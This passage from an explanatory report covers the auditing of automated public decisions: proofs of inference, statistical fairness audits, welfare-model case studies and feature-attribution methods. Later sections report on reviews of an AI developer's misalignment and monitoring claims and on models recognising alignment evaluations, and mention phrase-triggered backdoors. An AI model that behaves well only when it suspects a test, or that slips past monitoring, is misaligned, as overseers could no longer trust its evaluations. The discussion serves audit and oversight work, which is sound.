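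If the office has changed even one weight, the strings will differ. Other files may produce the same string, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing, so the commitment is *binding*. It is also *hiding*, since *c* reveals nothing about the model and the office can publish it without giving away a trade secret. The opening key *r* matters most when the secret is easy to guess. For example, the office could commit to each applicant's log entry in the same way. Without *r*, a neighbour who knew most of the applicant's details could hash guesses until one produced the matching string.

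A commitment cannot force the office to reveal the file it sealed. The office might refuse to hand over the key, or it might have sealed a meaningless file. Kroll and colleagues say that observers would then know that the office had misbehaved but not how, and suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing contents. The office could also seal one model and score people with another.

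### Proving that the sealed model made the decision

A *zero-knowledge proof* can rule out that kind of switch. It shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In the scheme that Kroll and colleagues propose, an agency publishes commitments to its decision policy (A), the inputs in a particular case (B) and the outcome (C). It then proves that the policy in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the outcome in C. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the policy, inputs or outcome. If A is the same for everyone, the agency has applied the same policy to everyone.

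In many of these systems, the agency writes out every intermediate result of the calculation, commits to them all and converts them into polynomials. Certain equations between the polynomials hold only if each step of the calculation is correct. The checker tests the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points, so if there are *N* points to choose from, a false equation passes with probability at most *d*/*N*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the points for this part of the proof from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false equation is extremely unlikely to pass. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the agency also mixes in random values that keep its answers from revealing the secret data.

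Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and programming errors produced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Publishing the code would not have settled these doubts, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw, and publishing the list of applicants would have violated their privacy.

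Under their proposal, the department would commit to its code well before the lottery and commit to the applications it received. It could draw the seed at a public ceremony, and would then prove that the code and applications produced the announced results. The department could still add fictitious applicants and give their places to anyone it chose. Preventing this requires additional methods, which researchers have developed for secure voting.

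### Proofs of fairness and of explanations

An agency can apply an unfair policy consistently, so researchers have also built proofs about the policy itself. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each person a fairness certificate for their own case. For a model *f* and an applicant *x*₀, the certificate is a number ε such that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀) for every *x* within a distance ε of *x*₀,

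where the distance ignores sensitive features such as gender. If ε is 0.5, everyone within 0.5 of the applicant on the other features gets the same result, whatever their gender. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the owner calculated ε correctly from the committed weights.

A high certificate is good evidence, but a low one could mean either that gender affects the result or just that the applicant is close to the cut-off, where a slightly lower rent would change the result even in a model that did not use gender. Yadav and colleagues tested very small neural networks, with around ten hidden units or fewer, and acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large ones. The later *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) uses bounds on a model's fairness that take less computation to prove, and its system works on a network with 47 million parameters.

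*ExpProof* (2025) describes a proof for explanations from LIME, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a result by slightly altering the input many times. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights and to a random number, which then determines the alterations. The proof shows that the result and the explanation came from the committed model and that LIME's estimate was close to the best fit. Fixing the random number in advance stops the owner from running LIME repeatedly and choosing the most flattering explanation. The proof can be valid even if LIME describes the model badly.

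### Proofs for language models

Language models are much larger, and until recently proving their computations took too long. According to *DiFR*, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which would mean about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Newer systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, according to the published proving times compared in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

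Solberg's system, Sable, proves a whole answer, including the random choice of each token and the point at which the model stopped. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works with a much larger model than Sable does and hides the weights. But according to Solberg, whose system competes with it, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default and does not check the random sampling. Solberg also says that a reply someone has cut short still passes the check.

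The benefits office could afford such proofs because it sends only 4,000 letters a year. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving all of them would cost about $256 and occupy one GPU for a little over four days. The proofs would take up roughly half a terabyte.

The bigger obstacle is that the office would have to use a modified model. Sable avoids the rounding problem by doing all the arithmetic in whole numbers, and the modified model's preferred next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. The loss in answer quality may be smaller than this mismatch, since two related models scored within 1.7 points of their originals on standard knowledge and maths tests. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so they can leak private information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so the system is suitable only for models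 whose weights are already public. The proofs can also expose applicants' data, so the office should show them only to people allowed to see that data.

Other systems save time by checking random parts of the calculation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a sample of them for checking, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in one run.

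Sampling catches large frauds much more reliably than small ones. If a fraction *σ* of the calculation is false, the probability that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*. When half the calculation is false, 105 checks are practically certain to find a fault. When 1% is false, they miss it about 35% of the time. FlashProve-Next, Song's system, uses one half as its default threshold because it targets large frauds. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically the whole calculation false. Song states that a provider could replace just under half of an answer's tokens and still pass. That threshold is much too loose for a letter to an applicant, where changing a few words could change the reason given.

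| System | Size of model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | About ten hidden units or fewer | About 1.17 minutes per person on a credit dataset | Yes | Fairness around one person's case |
| FairZK | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | Yes | A fairness bound for the model |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | The whole answer |
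| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes | One token by default |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds | By design, but the proof of this is unfinished for the version timed | Random parts of the calculation |

### What a valid proof leaves open

These proofs all show that someone followed a committed procedure, but the procedure may be wrong. Kroll and colleagues warn that a program can match its specification perfectly even if the specification is incorrect, unlawful or bad policy. In reply, Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. For example, if past investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, a risk model trained on their findings could keep singling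 out the people who live there, even though the office could prove that it had applied the model to everyone in the same way.

The inputs may also be false. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that outside tools' answers are true. In the applicant's log entry, the database returned an average district rent of €780. If that figure was five years old, a valid proof would confirm that the language model had received it, but the letter could still misinform the applicant about local rents.

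A proof that the committed language model wrote this letter from the committed prompt could even count against the office. The auditor would open the prompt and find nothing about the score, so the office could no longer claim that it had given the language model the reason the risk model selected this applicant.

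## Testing outputs against chosen inputs

An auditor who has the benefits office's stored inputs, and the version of the risk model that scored them, can run cases through the model and study the outputs. This kind of test, called a black-box audit, doesn't require knowing how the model combines its 30 features. It mostly answers the questions of behaviour and results.

### Counting errors by group

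Suppose a third of the office's 40,000 applicants were born abroad. The risk model has no feature for country of birth, but the city's population register records it, so an auditor can compare the two groups.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 26,667 | 13,333 |
| Sent to investigation | 2,400 (9%) | 1,600 (12%) |
| Investigation found a problem | 960 | 480 |
| Investigation found nothing | 1,440 | 1,120 |
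| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 5.4% | 8.4% |

The gap between 9% and 12% does not by itself show that the model is unfair, because applicants born abroad might make more mistakes on the form. But investigators found a problem in 40% of the flagged cases from people born in the country and only 30% of those from people born abroad, which gives some reason to doubt that explanation. This difference could also arise if more of the applicants born abroad scored just above the cut-off of 0.80, where fewer problems are expected, so the auditor should compare people with similar scores. If 40% of people who score 0.85 in one group have a real problem, but only 25% in the other do, the model is overstating the risk for the second group.

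The office cannot compute the false positive rate, which is the share of applicants with nothing wrong whom the model flags, because it has never checked the 36,000 applications that the model did not flag. It could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of them. If 1,000 random checks turn up 20 problems, the best estimate is that the model missed 720 in total, and the true number probably lies between about 440 and 1,110. Since the investigations found 1,440 problems, the model would have caught about two thirds of the total. Comparing what the model missed in each of the two groups would need a much bigger sample, because 20 problems are too few to split. The people checked are also not suspected of anything, which is a good reason to start with their paperwork instead of a home visit.

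Auditing is easier when auditors can assemble test cases with known answers. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes a well-known audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers built a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type, and found the programs 8.1% to 20.6% worse on women than on men, and 11.8% to 19.2% worse on darker faces than on lighter ones. A benefits office does not have a comparable set of cases with known correct answers.

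The standard also has to say which error rate counts, because a model usually cannot equalise them all. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the rates are tied together. If *p* is the share of a group with a real problem, *v* the share of flagged cases in which the problem is real, and *t* the share of problems that the model catches, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

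Suppose a model has *v* = 40% and *t* = 60% in both groups. If 6% of one group and 3% of the other have a problem, the false positive rates are 5.7% and 2.8%, so an honest applicant in the first group is about twice as likely to face an investigation. The office can correctly say that *v* and *t* are equal across the groups, while its critics correctly say that the false positive rates are not. An auditor who chooses between these measures after seeing the numbers is in effect choosing the audit's result.

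### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor who looks at too few cases may find a gap that is only chance, or miss one that is real. The usual way to choose the number is to fix both risks beforehand. Suppose the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 9% against 12%. The number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.09)² ≈ 1,640.

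The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the flag rates vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

A full year of the office's applications is more than enough for this comparison, except when a group is small. If only 500 of the 40,000 applicants belong to some group and the model flags 13% of them against 10% of everyone else, an auditor with the whole year's data would detect the difference only about half the time. A finding of no significant gap would then be weak evidence that the model treats the group equally, and the auditor should report how large a gap the test could have missed. Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a fair model has a 64% chance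 of failing at least one.

The calculation above also involves a legal choice. It presumes that the office treats both groups alike, and an office with a three-point gap would pass one time in five. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares a statistical test's starting assumption to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

A legislature could instead put the burden of proof on the office, requiring it to show that the model flags people born abroad at most one percentage point more often than others. If the true rates were both 10%, the office would need about 11,100 cases per group to have an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% level. It has 13,333 applicants born abroad in a year, so one year's data would be just enough. A town a tenth of the size would need either a looser standard or many years of data.

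### Changing one thing at a time

Group comparisons show that outcomes differ but not why. To find out why, the auditor can use paired tests, submitting two inputs that differ in one respect.

Suppose one of the 30 features is the language the applicant used on the form, and under the city's rules, language must not affect who is investigated. The auditor draws 3,000 stored applications at random, switches only the language in each, and runs both versions through the same model. Suppose none of the 3,000 results changes.

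That is good evidence, though it leaves room for a small effect. If language changes the result for a fraction *p* of applicants, the chance that 3,000 random pairs all miss it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. After *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 40,000 applications a year, a rate of 0.1% means the effect could reach as many as 40 people.

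Le Merrer and colleagues say that *N* clean queries guarantee a probability below 1/*N*, which is too optimistic as a limit on the true rate. If language affected one applicant in 3,000, an auditor testing 3,000 pairs would still find no effect about 37% of the time.

In this case, running the 30-feature model takes very little compute, so the auditor can test all 40,000 stored applications instead of 3,000 and find out exactly how many of last year's results depended on language. The rule of three then applies only to future applicants, and only if they resemble last year's. The rule matters more when pairs are harder to test, for example because a supplier limits the number of queries or someone has to read the letters.

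The auditor should also compare the scores. Most applicants score far from the cut-off, so a change of language can raise a score from 0.35 to 0.45 without changing the result. That increase still breaks the city's rule, and the same increase would send an applicant at 0.75 to investigation.

When some results change, the direction of the changes matters. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 pairs give different results, and that in 24 of them the model flags only the foreign-language version. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 700 audits. This calculation is McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that agree. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the 30 differences alone show that language changed those results, and the test shows that the changes mostly run against one group. A language model's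 output can vary by chance, so the auditor has to run each version of a prompt several times before attributing a difference to the changed word.

A weakness of paired tests is that changing one feature can create a person who could not exist. A 20-year-old with 25 years of employment is not a useful test of age discrimination, because the model was not trained on anyone like that and its output may be arbitrary. The auditor has to change the years of employment too, and must then report that the test measures the combined effect of age and years of employment.

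How useful a failed pair is in court depends partly on how the rule is worded. Le Merrer and colleagues, writing mainly about French law, distinguish an audit that checks a precise rule from one that explores how a system works. One counterexample proves that a system broke a precise rule, such as "language alone must never change the result". An exploratory audit typically builds a simplified copy of the system from its answers and studies the copy, which they think would be weak proof. But checking a rule often requires real people's data, and a judge may exclude evidence if the auditor had no right to use them. A public auditor with a statutory right to the files therefore has a large advantage over a journalist or an academic.

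### Looking for stand-ins

Removing a forbidden feature does not remove the information it carried. The benefits office's model has no feature for country of birth, yet it may have flagged applicants born abroad more often because of their household size, the language of their form or the number of addresses they have had.

Common plots of a model's behaviour can miss this entirely. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) examines partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input varies. These plots show only the model's inputs, so they will have no line for country of birth. They can also hide an effect by averaging. If a higher age raises men's scores by ten points and lowers women's by ten, and there are equal numbers of men and women, the line for age is flat.

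Their simulation of 2,000 job seekers includes this sort of pattern. Age raises the chance of an interview for one gender and lowers it for the other, and experience grows with age at a different rate for each. One of their models uses only experience, and its plot shows that more experience brings more interviews. Nobody would object to that, but the plot doesn't show that gender affected how much experience people had. The data were also skewed because 63% of one gender applied for the job and 23% of the other, and an auditor who plots the applicants' data learns nothing about those who never applied.

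To check whether the model's features stand in for country of birth, an auditor needs to obtain each applicant's country of birth and try to predict it from the 30 features. If even a good statistical method does no better than guessing, the features contain little that could stand in for it. If the prediction succeeds, the information is present, but the risk model may not be using it. To test the effect of household size, for example, the auditor can give every applicant the same household size, run the model again, move the cut-off so that it still selects 4,000 people, and recalculate the gap. If the gap falls from three percentage points to one, household size accounts for about two of them. This test can understate the effect when several features carry the same information, because language and past addresses may make up for the missing household size. The auditor should therefore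 also neutralise these features as a group.

Household size may be a legitimate factor, because a large household may have more incomes to declare and therefore more chances to make a mistake. The auditor can report how much of the gap comes from household size and how much that feature helps to find real problems. The city has to decide whether that help justifies the part of the gap that household size causes.

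### Rotterdam, Amsterdam and New York

Rotterdam used a risk model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and described their tests in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, relationship history and fluency in Dutch, and was trained on records of 12,707 earlier investigations. The reporters ran these records through the model to compare groups, and changed the circumstances of fictional people to see how their scores changed. Women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch tended to get higher risk scores.

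The tests of fictional people are strong evidence about the model's behaviour because the reporters had the model itself. The group comparisons are weaker evidence because they cover only people the city had already chosen to investigate, who may differ from other recipients in ways that affect the size of any gap.

Amsterdam took care to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model for welfare applications (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025, *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, MIT Technology Review). The city used only 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then tested its results for different groups. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though no feature recorded that background. The developers reweighted the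 training cases until the gap had largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications. This time Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam then dropped the model. It had passed its fairness test on old data and failed on new applicants within months, so passing a pre-launch test does not guarantee that a model will be fair in use. The pilot is also one of the better arguments for auditing, because the city had decided what to measure, measured it during a limited trial and acted on the result.

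New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias tests for software that substantially assists decisions about hiring or promotion, but leaves employers to decide whether they need one. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, an independent auditor must test the tool before its first use and every year afterwards, the employer must publish a summary, and violations cost up to $1,500 each. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The law sets no pass mark, though American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

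A single ratio can mislead because it depends on which outcome is counted. The benefits office flags 9% of applicants born in the country and 12% of those born abroad, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold. If the office instead counted the people it doesn't flag, 91% of one group and 88% of the other, the ratio would be 0.97, well above it. The law's formula works acceptably for hiring, where selection is a benefit and usually rare. An agency that used it for investigations could report the higher ratio without changing any decisions.

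Most employers never published a ratio. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the software. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its software assists decisions enough to be covered, and need not publish that judgment. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. For a public agency, the lesson is to require a published statement from every office that uses a model, including those that think they are exempt.

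### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can too easily give misleading results. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its results through biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. The auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a filter removes a chatbot's offensive answers, for instance, the auditor cannot learn from queries how the underlying model would behave without it.

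Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an algorithm-auditing company, rejected almost all of this in a 2024 post on the blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine*. O'Neil argues that an auditor's job is to determine whether something is going wrong, and that engineers should find out where. An auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest, because the firm would have a motive to find problems it could then be paid to fix. On hidden bias, O'Neil writes that "we don't actually care what the underlying reasoning looks like" if the system consistently passes a good battery of tests.

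The disagreement is partly about what "black-box" means. Casper and colleagues mean an audit in which the auditor invents inputs and submits them. O'Neil prefers to use all the available historical data to see how the system treated actual people, and considers this more thorough than using synthetic inputs. O'Neil is right when the question is about results, because the 1,120 people born abroad whom the benefits office investigated needlessly are better evidence of harm than invented applicants. But historical data cannot show what would have happened to the same person with a different rent, and it does not exist for a newly deployed model.

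O'Neil's argument also depends heavily on the word "consistently". Amsterdam's model passed in development and failed in the pilot. A battery of tests can also miss groups defined by a combination of attributes that nobody thought to check. If four groups are the same size, and a model flags 14% of foreign women and local men but 6% of foreign men and local women, then it flags 10% of women, men, foreigners and locals. It therefore passes every test that looks at one attribute at a time. The battery should include combinations, but their number doubles with each additional yes-or-no attribute, and the number of people in each shrinks. Constant monitoring, which O'Neil recommends in a reply to a reader, helps with change over time but not with a group that the auditor never counts.

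A more basic objection to judging only results is that a government office often owes the person affected by a decision a true reason for it, even though a company that sells a fair product may owe nobody an account of how it works. The EU's top court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which a record of good results cannot provide. An auditor who ignores the reasoning can still report on an agency's results, but not on whether the agency has met this part of its legal duty.

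Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for systems whose inputs vary most. An auditor can run every real applicant through the benefits model. Its 30 features would allow 10³⁰ possible applicants even if each feature could take only ten values, but most of those are absurd. The city's language model, by contrast, accepts any text, so some of the failures that worry Casper and colleagues, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular phrase, could go undetected through any number of ordinary queries. Their objection about cheating is less decisive, because an auditor can keep the test cases secret, draw them from live applications and insist on cryptographic proof that the tested model is the deployed one. These precautions are easier than examining the model's internals, but they don't uncover honest mistakes.

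Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur take a position between the two in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because queries yield concrete evidence, reveal little about a company's trade secrets, and can be reused after the company redesigns its model. They concede that queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In their view, how much more access an auditor needs depends on the hypothesis being tested, and once the auditor states that hypothesis precisely, what evidence is required becomes a statistical question.

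This is the most useful of the three arguments for someone planning an audit. An auditor can establish whether language changes the score by querying the system, but has to read the office's emails to establish why it included language. The proposed minimum is also stricter than it sounds. New York's law lets an auditor work from an employer's past results without submitting any queries, so many of the audits done under it don't meet the minimum. The argument's weak point is the claim that the evidence definitely belongs to the system, which is true only if the auditor queries the version that decides people's cases.

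### What outside reviewers learn from withheld material

Reviews of Anthropic, an AI developer, provide some evidence about how much access matters. In August 2026 the company published its *Risk Report* on the dangers of its own models and kept a fuller version private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, was able to read the private version.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three METR reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had less trust in Anthropic's safeguards. Based on examples left out of the public version of the report, they believed that Anthropic's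 monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Someone with only the public report could have reached the same overall verdict but been wrong about whether it depended on the models' limits or on good monitoring. This matters because a verdict that depends on the models' limits will stop holding as models become more capable, while one that depends on good monitoring might last.

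Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not independently examine the systems it described. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A later METR review, with much broader access, pointed in the same direction. It covered the section of Anthropic's August report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor overall. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*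 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The public therefore could not follow the reviewers' reasoning, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

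Two reviews of one company by one organisation do not prove that withheld material is usually unfavourable, but a public auditor should still include a similar table. If a supplier lets the auditor see the benefits model's error rates but forbids publishing them, the audit report can state that they exist, that the auditor saw them, and which findings depend on them. Readers can then tell which conclusions anyone could check and which they must take on trust.

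### When the system can recognise the test

All of these tests depend on a system behaving the same way under test as in actual use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. An engineer had to program this behavior, but a language model can detect the signs of a test even if nobody designed it to.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it would behave as intended. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that let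 people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

The test results cannot rule out that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, though the 96% does not show that it did. A model that always behaves well and one that does so only when it suspects a test would produce the same outputs. Interpreting the 96% also requires knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so nearly everywhere, its suspicion can hardly separate tests from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both how inclined four models were to distinguish tests from real use and how well they could do it. The distinction matters because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one.

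Anthropic lists among the limitations in its August report that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised the same issue in March 2026 as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The benefits office's risk model can't recognise a test, because it receives 30 numbers and applies the same calculation to them whoever sends them. The supplier might recognise one if the auditor's queries came from a separate account at an odd hour, and could secretly send them to a version that gives better outputs. The language model that drafts the letters could probably recognise a test if it received a batch of near-identical prompts about an applicant called Test Person, with a round income and no address. These would look artificial to anyone, and the model was trained on a vast amount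 of human writing.

The auditor can make the test harder to recognise by taking real prompts, changing one detail in each, and sending them through the office's usual software during ordinary work. The surest check is to compare the test's draft letters with drafts the office actually used. Suppose the auditor checks 200 drafts of each kind against the application forms and finds that 4 test drafts and 16 real ones misstate a fact on the form. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred audits. The auditor should then report the error rate in the real drafts, 8%, and find out how the AI system could tell the test from real work.

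## Testing explanations that attribute a decision to its inputs

The benefits office's language model writes its letters without access to the risk score. The office could improve on this by running software that estimates how much each of the 30 features contributed to the score, and putting the largest contributions into the prompt. The letters would then draw on a calculation about the risk model itself. An auditor would still have to check whether that calculation gives a faithful explanation, which is difficult because the standard methods measure different things.

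### Four ways to explain one score

LIME approximates the risk model for cases similar to one applicant. It makes perhaps 1,000 slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then finds the weighted sum of the features that best reproduces the scores, giving the closest copies the most influence. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For the applicant who declared an income of €1,400 and a rent of €1,150 and scored 0.83, LIME might estimate that each extra €100 of rent adds 0.04 to the score. The user must choose how widely the copies vary, and a different choice can produce different weights.

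To find a counterfactual explanation, the software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that reverses the decision. If *x* is the data and *f*(*x*) the model's decision, this is the change *v* with the smallest size ‖*v*‖ for which *f*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *f*(*x*). In this case, a rent of €1,050 would have lowered the score to 0.79, under the cut-off of 0.80. Someone has to decide how to measure size, for instance whether €100 of rent is a bigger change than one more person in the household. Most software stops at a small change that may not be the smallest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call this a weak counterfactual, and reserve "strong" for one that is certain to be the smallest.

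An anchor is a rule, such as "income below €1,500 and rent above €1,000", that the applicant fits and under which the model nearly always gives the same result. Its precision is the share of people fitting the rule who get that result, and its coverage is the share of all people who fit the rule.

SHAP divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint profit among players. With *d* features, the share of feature *j* is

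Φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*J*|! × (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *s*(*J* with *j*) − *s*(*J*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *J* of features that leaves out *j*. The term *s*(*J*) is the average score when the features in *J* have the applicant's values and the others take their values from the reference group. In other words, SHAP adds the applicant's features one at a time, notes how far the score moves when *j* enters, and averages this over every possible order. With 30 features, more than 500 million sets leave out any given one, so the software often estimates the sum from a sample.

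### What a Shapley split hides

Suppose a model has two features, A and B. It gives a score of 0 with neither, 10 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 30 with both.

| Order of entry | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

On its own, A adds 10 points and B adds none. Together they add 30, and the formula splits the extra 20 equally between them. The resulting shares, "A 20, B 10", correctly add up to 30 but don't show that B has an effect only in combination with A.

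A second model could give 20 points for A alone, 10 for B alone and 30 for both. Its inputs do not interact, but its Shapley split is the same as the first model's. Suppose the office investigates everyone who scores 15 or more, and an applicant proves that B was a clerical error. Removing B cuts the first model's score from 30 to 10, so the applicant should not have been investigated, but it cuts the second model's score only to 20, so the investigation stands. An auditor who had only the explanation could not tell these cases apart.

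### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of data.

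One model was a neural network trained on seven features of defendants whom the COMPAS tool had scored. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Agreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles, where most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into patches, ranking the patches almost alike, with a correlation of 0.90.

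Some of this disagreement is harmless. If the office's score rises with rent up to €1,000 and then levels off, LIME will give rent almost no weight for someone who pays €1,150, because small changes in rent at that level don't affect the score. SHAP will give it a large share, because most people in the reference group pay less. Both results are correct, but an applicant who reads in a letter that rent was "the main reason" can't tell which of these facts is meant.

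Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of them and asked how to resolve the conflict, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no answer. An auditor also cannot treat agreement between methods as confirmation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. If two methods then agree, the model may have become simpler, or both methods may be wrong in the same way.

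### Why an attribution can mislead even when the sum is right

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing on some of the questions people use them to answer. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between this person's output and the reference average. It is linear if, when the features don't interact, each one gets the share it would get on its own.

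Completeness can cause trouble even when a model has a single feature. If the model uses only rent, SHAP must attribute to rent the whole difference between the applicant's score and the reference average. If both are 0.83, rent gets a share of zero, even if a rent €100 lower would have cut the score to 0.50. The applicant wants to know what a small change would have done, but the share depends on how the model scores people whose rents are far from the applicant's.

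The theorem generalises this. Suppose an auditor wants to decide from the attributions whether a higher rent raises the score near this applicant or lowers it. Take the auditor's chance of being right for the least favourable model of each kind, and call these two chances the specificity and the sensitivity. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its results,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

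A coin toss achieves 50% on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss. Increasing a feature with a positive share does not necessarily raise the output, and a feature with a zero share may still be relevant.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the reference group includes people outside the applicant's neighbourhood. It also assumes that the model could come from a family whose members can behave one way near the applicant and almost any way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but models that add up weighted features do not, and SHAP describes those models correctly.

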